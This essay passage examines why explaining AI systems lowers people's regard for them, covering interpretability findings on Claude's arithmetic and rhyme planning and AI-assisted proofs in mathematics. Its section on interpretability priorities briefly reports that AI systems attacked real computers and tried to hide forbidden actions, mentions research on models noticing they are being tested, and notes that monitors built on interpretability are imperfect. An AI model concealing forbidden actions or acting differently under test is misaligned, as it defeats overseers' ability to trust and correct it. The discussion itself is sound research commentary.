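Researchers can also apply a double standard by accident when they test a machine. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When he gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

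### People described as mechanisms

To find out whether people apply the discount only to machines, we also need to know how they react to a mechanical explanation of a person. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has studied such reactions, though in connection with free will and moral responsibility. According to *Scientific Challenges to Free Will*, what worries people is mechanism, the view that the brain's parts, their organisation and their interactions can fully explain the mind. A complete explanation of this kind would decompose a person into parts and their interactions.

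In *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, Nahmias (2006) asked students to imagine a planet called Erta, whose inhabitants look, talk and behave much like us. In one version, Ertan neuroscientists have discovered that chemical reactions and neurological processes completely cause every decision an Ertan makes. In the other, Ertan psychologists have discovered that thoughts, desires and plans do. In both versions, these causes stem from the Ertans' genes and surroundings, so their decisions are equally predetermined.

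Of the students who read about brain processes, 18% said that Ertans can act of their own free will, and 19% said that Ertans deserve credit or blame. Among those who read about thoughts and desires, the figures were 72% and 77%. The gap is very large, though these results include only 49 students. Nahmias, in *Is Free Will an Illusion?*, reports the same pattern from a 2007 study with Coates and Kvaran. FORRT's *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Mechanism*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2007 study, and it succeeded.

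A mechanical description can therefore lower people's opinion of beings much like themselves. This suggests that the lowered opinion of AI is part of a general reaction to mechanism, although the evidence is indirect because the students judged the Ertans' freedom and blame, not their intelligence or skill at chess.

The reaction could still be a mistake that people make about everyone. Nahmias thinks many readers take the neuroscientists' discovery to mean that the Ertans' thoughts and desires have no influence on what they do, because brain processes bypass them. But having a thought may simply be certain brain processes at work. Readers who overlook this possibility treat part of making a decision as a rival cause of it, like someone who says that a program can't really play chess because it only multiplies numbers.

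How an author presents the mechanism also matters. In a pilot study with 152 people, Nahmias described an imaginary experiment in which brain scans predicted which course a student would choose. One group read about it under a headline announcing that free will is an illusion, with quotations from a scientist saying the same, and 63% said the experiment was evidence against free will. In the other group, whose headline announced that neuroscientists had discovered how free will works, only 16% said so. A Big Questions Online article reports that most people still credit a person with free will even when brain events make the person's decisions fully predictable. People may therefore react less to the mechanism than to what they think it implies. Similarly, claims about whether machines have minds affected people more than accounts of how the machines work.

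In the 2006 study, about a third of the students who read the neuroscientists' version failed a check on whether they had understood and accepted it, and Nahmias left them out of the main results. Three quarters of these excluded students said that the Ertans had free will. Their comments often said that Ertans are like us, and that brain chemistry and genes can't account for everything we do. These students protected their opinion of the Ertans by rejecting the explanation. It is much harder to reject the explanation of a chess program, because its programmers can show anyone the code. So even if people reacted identically to every mechanical explanation they accepted, they could still discount machines far more often than they discount humans.

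### When people already know the result

Two people who learn that a machine passed a test and how it did so should reach the same estimate of its abilities, even if they learn these facts in opposite orders, because they end up with the same information. In the earlier example of 1,000 machines, a machine that passed using the narrow method has a 10% chance of general ability, whichever fact they learn first.

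Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once we know it, could make the order matter. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes experiments with short accounts of obscure events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Some participants didn't learn the result. The others each read one of four possible results, presented as the true one. Everyone then estimated how probable each result had been, given the facts in the account.

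People who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Reporting a result made it seem more probable in all 24 comparisons across the experiments, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed important. The fact that British officers had learned caution after sharp setbacks mattered more to people who believed the British had won than to those who believed the Gurkas had won.

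In a further experiment, Fischhoff told participants a result and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still overestimated how well they would have predicted it. Fischhoff accepts that learning a result can be a good reason to change one's mind about how such events usually go, but argues that this probably doesn't explain most of the effect. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 experiments, with 890 participants, and two failed attempts.

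Hindsight could affect people's opinion of chess programs in a similar way. Predictions from before Deep Blue's match show that chess was a hard problem. Even McDermott, who knew very well how such programs worked, had expected to wait much longer for one to win. But after Deep Blue won, its speed might seem to have made victory certain, and the months its builders spent on the evaluation function might seem unimportant. Someone who learned about minimax at the same time could easily conclude that chess had never been hard.

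But Fischhoff's participants judged how probable a result was, not how difficult it was to achieve. Someone may think a well-prepared mountaineer was bound to reach the summit and still admire the climb. Hindsight bias could explain the lowered opinion of AI only if people also treated predictable successes as easy.

Fischhoff's experiments were not about machines, and none of the AI experiments described so far varied whether people learned of a success or its explanation first. Researchers could show one group the design of a game-playing program and ask how well it will play, before revealing its results. A second group would see the results first, then the design, and say how well they would have expected such a program to play. If hindsight affects how people judge explained machines, the second group should report higher expectations than the first. Asking both groups how hard the program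 was to build would show whether hindsight also makes the achievement look easier.

### Changing the standard afterwards

In *The AI effect today*, Krašovec (2025) writes that people's criteria for intelligence seem to be whatever AI can't do yet, but goes too far in saying that people always deny a machine's intelligence after it succeeds. When Searle dismissed Deep Blue, he was making the same kind of objection he had made to all computer programs 16 years earlier. He may have been wrong, but he didn't invent a new standard to exclude Deep Blue.

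Changing a standard after a result isn't necessarily biased either, as Hofstadter's change of mind about chess showed. A doctor who finds that a blood test comes back positive for healthy people should stop trusting it. The change is suspicious if the only thing wrong with the old standard is that a machine met it, or if many people would fail the new one. Critics can guard against this bias by writing down in advance what would change their minds.

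Krašovec attributes the habit of denying that machines are intelligent to how people experience their own minds. People know their own intelligence only as something they are aware of, so they can't help connecting intelligence with self-awareness. When a machine starts to behave intelligently, they must either accept that it is self-aware, which they are sure is false, or deny that it is intelligent. On this account, ELIZA's users could enjoy treating it as a person because it was plainly not intelligent, and denial became common only as AI improved.

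The evidence doesn't fit this history very well. The critics McCorduck described, whom Krašovec also quotes, were already dismissing checkers programs, and most of the sayings about the AI effect date from the 1970s and 1980s. Many people also seem able to separate thinking from feeling. In the study by Chen and colleagues, participants rated language models moderately on capacities such as reasoning and very low on emotions.

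The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, who use "AI effect" in a different sense, tested whether news about AI changes people's standards for being human. They ran five studies with 5,111 participants and summarised the results in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Some participants read about advances in AI, while others read about another subject, such as trees, or nothing at all. Those who read about AI then rated traits that people think AI lacks, such as having beliefs or a personality, as more essential to being human. In one study, merely mentioning advances in AI had this effect.

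The participants rated logic, memory and language, which they thought AI shared with people, as no less essential than before. Their response therefore only partly resembles moving the goalposts, since a person doing that would say that language had never mattered much. They also rated what is essential to being human, which differs from what is essential to intelligence. A sense of humour, for example, might be essential only to being human.

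People may naturally answer such a question by emphasising the differences. Someone who has just read about wolves might mention tameness when asked what makes a dog a dog, without thinking any less of wolves. The articles also reported what AI could do but didn't explain how, so the studies can't show that an explanation changes anyone's standard.

### An exaggerated picture of people

Cameron Buckner, who described the redescription fallacy with Millière, argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021) that when critics compare machines with people, they often define a mental capacity by the human version and then exaggerate how well people perform. He calls this mistake "anthropofabulation". Critics who insist on "real" or "genuine" intelligence can tighten the definition each time an animal or machine meets it, until it reaches or exceeds the limit of what people can do.

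Researchers who study animal minds have made the same mistake. In some comparisons, Buckner writes, children sat on the lap of a familiar caregiver while chimpanzees faced strangers through a plastic screen. The researchers overlooked the difference because they assumed that human abilities don't depend on such help.

One of Buckner's examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which played more than 100 million games against itself. Lee Sedol, the champion it beat in 2016, could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner argues that critics undercount human experience when they take such figures as proof that neural networks learn very inefficiently. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from thousands of angles, and the brain may replay the experience many times during sleep and daydreaming. Buckner would count those ten minutes as tens of thousands of examples.

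Each of Lee's games would have to count as 2,000 for him to match AlphaGo's practice. Buckner thinks that brains may replay some experiences thousands of times, so this is possible, but some of the evidence for replay comes from rats in mazes. The argument shows that nobody knows how to count human practice fairly, but not that Lee and AlphaGo learned equally efficiently.

Buckner's point about self-knowledge is more relevant to the discount. In experiments on "choice blindness", people choose one of several options, and the researcher distracts them and then hands them a different one. When asked why they chose the option they were handed, most people give reasons, often without noticing the switch. Their reasons sound ordinary, but they can't have caused the choice. A grandmaster's account of finding a move may be much more accurate, but it still isn't a record of what happened in the grandmaster's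 brain. Explaining a chess program can therefore lead to the unfair comparison that McDermott warned about, between a full record of the program's search and a person's own impression of insight.

People also tend to dislike mechanical explanations. Buckner describes a study in which a program played Frogger, a video game about crossing a road, and explained its moves in different ways. People preferred reasons that researchers had collected from human players to the program's numerical confidence in each move, even though the numbers were more accurate and the human reasons had no direct connection with how the program chose its moves. The study measured how satisfying the explanations were, so people who disliked the numbers didn't necessarily think the program played worse.

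Millière and Rathkopf identify a related bias they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a machine's solution must lack generality if it differs from the human one, even when the machine does as well as people or better. For example, a language model might learn a general method of addition that nobody uses. It could still add, perhaps more reliably than people. Millière and Rathkopf think some linguists make this mistake when they define grammatical competence by the rules they believe human brains follow. Language models then fail by definition, however good their grammar is and whatever researchers find inside them.

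This criticism applies only to conclusions about ability, not to linguists who are asking how people use language.

### When the human method really is better

Critics can reply that they prefer some human methods because those methods work in more situations. A child who has learned to carry digits can add numbers of any length. A program that looks up sums in a table of every pair of numbers below 1,000 stores a million answers but can't add 1,000 and 1. Anyone who thinks less of the program after seeing the table has learned of a real limit on what it can do.

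In a preprint, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) wrote that a model using a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't apply them flexibly to new cases. They object only to judging a model by its resemblance to people instead of by how general and flexible its method is. Buckner likewise points out that IBM would have had to reprogram Deep Blue completely for it to play another game. He leaves open whether neural networks can transfer what they learn to radically different tasks, and doesn't count doubts about this as bias.

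It can also be fair to ask a machine for more evidence than a person, because narrow methods are more common among machines. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* similarly warns that AI systems may do well on exams written for people, such as medical licensing exams, through memorisation or shortcuts. Asking a machine new questions corrects for this difference between machines and people, but it would be chauvinism to reject its answers because it reached them in an unfamiliar way.

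Critics who prefer the human method should therefore be able to name a situation in which it works and the machine's method fails. Sometimes they can, as with image-recognition networks, which can mislabel a photograph after a change too slight for people to see. Buckner reports that networks trained only on images altered in this way still classified new, ordinary photographs well. The networks were apparently using real regularities in photographs that people don't notice or don't use. Their method works on new photographs, but not on ones altered to cause errors. This is a good reason not to rely on such a network to check passports, where someone might alter a photograph on purpose, but that risk matters little when sorting holiday pictures.

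## Taking apart language models and AI mathematics

A critic has to know a machine's method to name a situation in which it fails. People knew how ELIZA, Deep Blue and IBM's dictation system worked because people had designed them. The steps a language model uses to summarise a contract or prove a theorem come from training rather than design, so researchers have to look for them afterwards inside the network. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that when such a system summarises a financial document, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level", why it chooses certain words over others.

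### Descriptions that fit every answer

Describing a language model as a next-word predictor doesn't explain how it makes its predictions. To correctly predict what comes after "36 + 59 =", a model has to add the numbers, retrieve a memorized sum or get to 95 in some other way. The description fits a model that uses any of these methods, and also one that wrongly answers 85.

An agent, the kind of system that now does long programming and research tasks, is similarly usually described as a language model in a loop with tools. A short program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished.

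The patient clerk who could play Shannon's chess could run this loop too, except that at one step the clerk has to get the next action from the model. Everything that seemed to need intelligence happens at that step, so the loop doesn't break the agent's ability into simpler parts.

These generic descriptions are true of a system whatever it answers. But an account of how the system produced a particular answer would have been different if the answer had been. For example, ELIZA's queue explains why the program brought up the boyfriend, and IBM's word counts explain why its system wrote "speech" instead of "beach".

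A full list of the multiplications behind one of a neural network's answers runs to billions of steps, and a person who read all of it still wouldn't know why the network answered 95. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, look for explanations specific to one answer and short enough to understand.

### Addition on a circle

One of the most complete accounts of how a neural network works describes a tiny one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock 100 + 50 is 37, because the count returns to 0 after 112.

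The network had learned to do this with trigonometry. It turned each number a into a position on a circle, given by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. It then combined the two positions using identities from school mathematics, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gave every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The right answer scores 1, the highest value a cosine can have, but with k = 1 an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.998. The network therefore added up the scores for several values of k, relying mainly on five. With just k = 1 and k = 50, the right answer would score 2 and an answer that is wrong by one would score only 0.06, because k = 50 puts the two answers on nearly opposite sides of the circle.

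Early in training, the same network had memorised the examples it had seen, about 30% of all possible sums, and did badly on the rest. Much later, it began to get the rest right too. Someone who examined it early on would have found a lookup table and correctly expected little of it, but that judgement would no longer have held after further training.

Readers who thought the trained network was still reproducing memorized answers should be more impressed by it after reading this explanation. Few are likely to react as Weizenbaum predicted, with "I could have written that", because hardly anyone would think of adding whole numbers with cosines. The explanation also shows that the network can do very little, since it only adds numbers on a clock of one fixed size and does nothing further with the sum.

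### Two paths to 95

Language models are much larger, and researchers can follow only parts of what they do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron often seems to have several unrelated functions, so they trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million "features", many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyme. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others as the network produced the answer. Because this tracing describes the imitation, they then weakened or strengthened the features in the original model and checked whether its answer changed as expected.

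When the model adds 36 and 59, it follows two paths at once. One path uses features for "about 36" and "about 60" to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learns to add separately, so its explanation needn't match its method. Claude's explanation is no better a record of how it added than the reasons people in the choice-blindness experiments gave for choices they hadn't made.

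Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had described something similar in other language models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They found a fairly small set of neurons that each follow a rough rule. For example, one neuron might become active when the answer falls within a certain range and make every number in that range more likely. No single rule gives the answer, but enough of them together usually make the right number the most likely. They called this a "bag of heuristics" and distinguished it from both memorising the answers and using a proper algorithm.

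"Bag of heuristics" sounds like a debunking, while Lindsey and colleagues list similar mechanisms under "sophisticated strategies". Readers differ partly because they compare the model with different things. Two paths that meet at the right answer look ingenious compared with a table of every sum, but makeshift compared with the method children learn at school, which works for numbers of any length. The comparison with the school method matters in practice, because rough rules about ranges offer no obvious way to add two fifty-digit numbers in one step. This limit applies mainly to answers produced in one step, since a model can also write out its working or call a calculator.

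Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 active where nobody had asked for a sum. In a list of academic references, the model was about to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes are numbered from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature helped to produce the final 5. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the model wrote 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement of about 39 minutes would end. A trick for passing arithmetic tests would probably not appear in bibliographies. This makes the ability look larger, because the model has to recognise that a sum is needed before it can use the feature.

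### Rhymes, capitals and opposites

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude plans rhymes ahead, though many people assume that a language model can't plan because it writes one word at a time. They asked Claude for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

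The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word. The model ended its line with that word 70% of the time, usually rewriting the rest of the line to fit, for example by adding a lone white rabbit to a poem about moonlight.

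Here a specific account contradicted what people had inferred from a generic one. But the example is a single line of verse, and the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans. Readers reacted differently to such results in the comments on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the research. One comment describes a related case, in which the model has to predict "astronomer" in order to write "an", as "very, very small scale planning". Another calls the addition study "seriously cool" and takes it as a sign that researchers are beginning to break down what language models compute. Both can be right, since the first is about how far ahead the model plans and the second is about how much of its computation researchers can now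 explain.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. They also found a shortcut that went directly from the question to the answer. The model had both a narrow method and a more general one, so finding the shortcut would have been a poor reason to conclude that it couldn't take the two steps.

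When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same features for "small" and "opposite" each time, and separate features for the language of the reply. By altering these features, the researchers could change only the language, or change "opposite" to "synonym" and get a suitable word in all three languages. IBM's translation program of the 1980s had only probabilities connecting English words to French ones. The newer model relies partly on something closer to a shared idea of smallness, though English is still a kind of default.

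Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they describe are successes. Anthropic adds that even for a short, simple prompt, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the results for a few dozen words. An agent may write millions of words in a day, so analyzing all of its output this way would take far longer.

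### Why the full account is no longer the main aim

Nanda, whose work on the 113-hour clock had raised hopes of taking whole networks apart, later led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems on which it could measure its progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited as an example Anthropic's research on whether a model notices that it is being tested, where a simple way of adjusting the model's internal activity had worked better than complicated methods.

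A year later Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. Its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and partial accounts had become more necessary. Claude and other systems had attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking". Newer models can also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less.

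The tools that Lindsey considers promising translate a model's activity into sentences rather than breaking it into simpler steps. Anthropic describes one in which Claude learns to put its own internal states into readable text. Lindsey says the company already uses monitors based on such tools, though they aren't reliable enough to be its main defence. A translation may show that a model suspects it is being tested without showing how millions of multiplications produce that suspicion. So researchers who set out to explain the model in non-mental terms now often find mental terms more useful. That doesn't prove the model has a mind, but it is the opposite of what people expect if they think looking inside will reveal only machinery.

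Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, thinks the pessimism about full accounts rests on a misreading. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, reconsiders a famous neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata argues that the neuron detects a pointed shape that both have. As IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job.

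An OpenAI employee thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, a survey of the reactions, judged it good work that some readers had oversold. He noted that the often-quoted jump from 1.7% of neurons to 90% doesn't compare like with like. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the older model behind the 1.7% figure. It also gives Nanda's objection that knowing part of what each neuron does is far from a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with another one.

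The number of neurons that work together therefore matters as much as the number that have labels. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that keeping only the most active 8% or so of certain neurons for each word barely worsened one model's predictions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes a similar test on 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The biggest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. If that trend continues, an explanation of one answer from a large model could be too long for anyone to follow, even if every neuron had a clear label.

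Hardly any of the abilities that people now argue about, such as writing a working program or a convincing essay, have been explained the way chess and dictation were. Someone who finds a chatbot's essay less impressive "now that we know how it works" usually knows how language models are trained and how they produce text in general, but not how the model arrived at that essay's argument. Admirers can't point to a mechanism and call it reasoning either, except in a few small cases like Dallas and the rabbit. For most purposes, both sides have to judge the systems by what they do.

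### Tao's magic trick

The mathematician Terence Tao offered a more careful deflationary account in a December 2025 post on Mastodon. He doubted that current tools could produce genuine artificial general intelligence but thought that "artificial general cleverness" was becoming a reality. He defined general cleverness as the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means, which might be random, rely on brute force, be impossible to interpret, or come from similar tricks in the training data. He didn't count this as true intelligence, but he thought it could succeed at more and more tasks, especially when strict checks filter out the failures and the work is done at a scale no individual could match.

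Tao found the combination useful and impressive but also "fundamentally unsatisfying and disappointing". He compared this to the way "one's awe at an amazingly clever magic trick can dissipate", or turn into technical respect, once you learn how the magician did it. This describes the discount well, and Tao separates it from any judgement of what the tools can do. He suggests that people are puzzled because cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in humans but much less so in AI. Chollet made nearly the same point about skill at chess.

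The comparison fits Tao's cases better when someone traces a solution to a trick in an old paper, because the audience then sees how it was done. If no one can interpret how the solution was found, the audience still knows only that there is a trick.

Checking and scale explain more, but they amplify the ability that individual attempts already have and can't make up for having almost none. Suppose one attempt in a thousand at a problem succeeds and a checker rejects every failure. With 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%, so a system that is wrong on nearly every attempt becomes almost perfectly reliable. If only one attempt in a billion succeeds, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is about one in 100,000.

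A checker helps more if it can also test intermediate steps. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and each guess at a step has one chance in a thousand of being right. Guessing all ten at once would take about 10^30 attempts, while checking each step before guessing the next would take about 10,000. But someone has to know which ten statements to aim for. A computer can confirm that a statement follows from the previous ones, but not that it will help complete the proof. Choosing the right intermediate statements is much of what mathematicians admire in one another.

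According to OpenAI's summary of Tao's views, by March 2026 he was using AI for more mathematical tasks than a year before. He expected that routine problem-solving would take little effort, and that the scarce skills would be choosing the problem, designing the workflow and checking the result.

### Ten thousand agents

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The solution is a computer-checked proof that, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, the equations can "blow up", giving infinite speeds. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

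The figures of ten thousand agents and 88 hours measure the effort but don't explain how any agent found the decisive step. People may call the result brute force because of them, as they did with Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second, but for Deep Blue there was also a full account of what the machine did to each position. Ten thousand blind guesses would not get far among the possible proofs of even a modest theorem, so most of the explanation must lie in what made the agents' attempts good.

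Part of that explanation is in dispute. On the same day, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted papers on how certain fluid equations break down under a smooth outside force. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen it. The dispute is about credit, but it also affects what the proof shows about the agents. If the main idea came from people, the proof is weaker evidence that the agents can invent such ideas. It would still show that they could turn an idea into a complete proof, for a problem that specialists had not solved in decades.

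The next day the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Tao's response. Tao wrote that people were mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion", and that even a rumour about someone's research could now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten" the problem before the research had time to develop. He feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas. Nine months earlier he had been explaining why such tools disappoint, but now he was complaining that they worked too well for the good of the field.

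In November, Tao wrote about a further advance by Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had used AI heavily to prove that the equations can blow up with no outside force.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge and Claude had by then proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the best-known open question in mathematics. The hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, states roughly that the prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as possible. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

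*Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, in the Hindustan Times, outlines the method. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers. His argument uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. The mathematician, Alpöge, found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that it "far outpaced me" near the end.

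The proof recombines known ideas, joining Stepanov's 1969 argument to others, but so do most of the proofs that mathematicians admire, including those that Stepanov's successors worked out by hand. Stepanov's argument had been available to everyone in the field for 57 years, and calling the proof "recombination" doesn't explain how Alpöge and Claude found the combination that works.

Alpöge's part in the work is a stronger reason for caution. He is a gifted mathematician who had dreamed of solving this problem since his student days, and he steered the work, so the proof doesn't show what Claude would have done alone. Observers quoted in *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, also in the Hindustan Times, see it as an early case of "centaur science", in which people and machines find what neither could find separately. The account of who did what also comes from an employee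 of the company that makes Claude, and no computer check can confirm it. However, Alpöge admits that he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". So Claude is unlikely to have been passing on his ideas in those parts, as Jones passed on the grandmasters' moves.

Lean confirms that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but, as Tao's post had anticipated, people still had to check that the statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof relied on no extra assumption. Within a day, two independent groups had announced "full confidence" in the proof. Within a week, Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*.

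Mathematicians could thus be sure of the result before any of them understood it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, on the news site Head Topics, that working through an ordinary proof line by line should give a reader a deep understanding of why the theorem is true. He expected this proof to satisfy him too, because the computer checks proofs much more strictly than he does, but he added, "Does that mean I understand it? Not yet." Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, called the announcement historic and said that the journey to real understanding would be "long and difficult".

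This is the reverse of Tao's magic show. The audience has inspected the result and knows that it is genuine, but the method is obscure even to the person on stage. The Lean file completely breaks down the argument for the theorem into lines that follow from earlier ones by rules a clerk could apply, but it doesn't show how Claude found the argument. A reader could understand all 76,000 lines and still have no idea why Claude tried that chain of transformations rather than another.

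The reactions were correspondingly different from those to Deep Blue. Kontorovich described something like an out-of-body experience when he heard himself say that the problem was solved. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, summed up his thoughts on the recent run of proofs by typing the same expletive four times. Tao's description of cleverness is still the most carefully reasoned case for being less impressed. The proof is compatible with that description, but so is almost any success, because the description doesn't specify any problem that such tools would be unable to solve.

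Awe may still fade if mathematicians make the proof clear, as Minsky's remark about theorems suggests. Students may one day wonder why the problem took so long to solve. It will then be worth remembering that in October 2026, a month before the proof appeared, Tao suggested that people and AI together might settle the question by 2050.

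## Judging progress toward general intelligence

A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis may still do ordinary office work badly, so it is hard to say how close it is to general intelligence. Some people conclude that chess, dictation and translation each needed less intelligence than expected, so machines' success at them didn't show how far away general intelligence is. Others suspect that general intelligence consists of many such abilities. If so, anyone who dismisses each ability once it is explained will fail to notice when machines have them all.

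### The monkey and the moon

Bar-Hillel, who thought that no program could work out which kind of pen the toy box was in, also coined the term "first-step fallacy". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the term. In a passage quoted by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), he described the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since their first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. Mitchell found the same thinking in descriptions of Deep Blue and GPT-3 as steps towards something much bigger.

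The comparison to a monkey that climbs a tree to reach the moon suits Deep Blue well. Neither its search nor its scores for rooks helped anybody build a translator. But we can see the monkey's mistake only because we know what a moon landing takes, and nobody knows what general intelligence takes. A better clue is whether the method that solved one task also helps with the next. IBM's formula for dictation also worked for translation, and a single language model now translates, writes programs and works on proofs. That is some reason to think such models are progress toward general intelligence, although it doesn't show how much more is needed.

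We don't know how far AI is from general intelligence, and the distance may be short. If people overestimated what chess and translation required, they may also be overestimating what legal work or scientific research requires. The discovery that chess doesn't need general intelligence is therefore no reason to expect slow progress.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) defended some moving of the goalposts for general intelligence. Developers had overcome several obstacles that once seemed to stand between machines and general intelligence, yet models still could not take over most office jobs. Patel had expected certain abilities to be enough for a job. Because the job still needed a person, he thought it reasonable to conclude that intelligence and work involve more than he had realised.

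Patel saw a further sign in AI companies paying suppliers for environments where models practice using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, general intelligence is not imminent. But the training could be useful even if models will soon learn on the job. A company might want a model that can use Excel this year, and practice in enough different environments might help a model learn how to learn.

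### A sum of explained parts

No single ability is general intelligence. A critic can correctly say this each time a machine gains a new ability, even when that ability is the last one the machine needs to be generally intelligent.

Ignoring many pieces of weak evidence can mean missing strong evidence overall. Suppose that 10% of systems have general ability, and that those systems are one and a half times as likely as the others to pass a certain test. A pass raises the probability that a system has general ability from 10% to about 14%, so ignoring it does little harm. But if a system passes ten such tests, and the results are independent once general ability is accounted for, the probability rises to about 86%, while a person who ignored each pass would still estimate 10%.

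The condition about independence matters because developers could have prepared the system for each of the ten tests separately. It could then pass them all without general ability, so the ten passes would be weak evidence of that ability.

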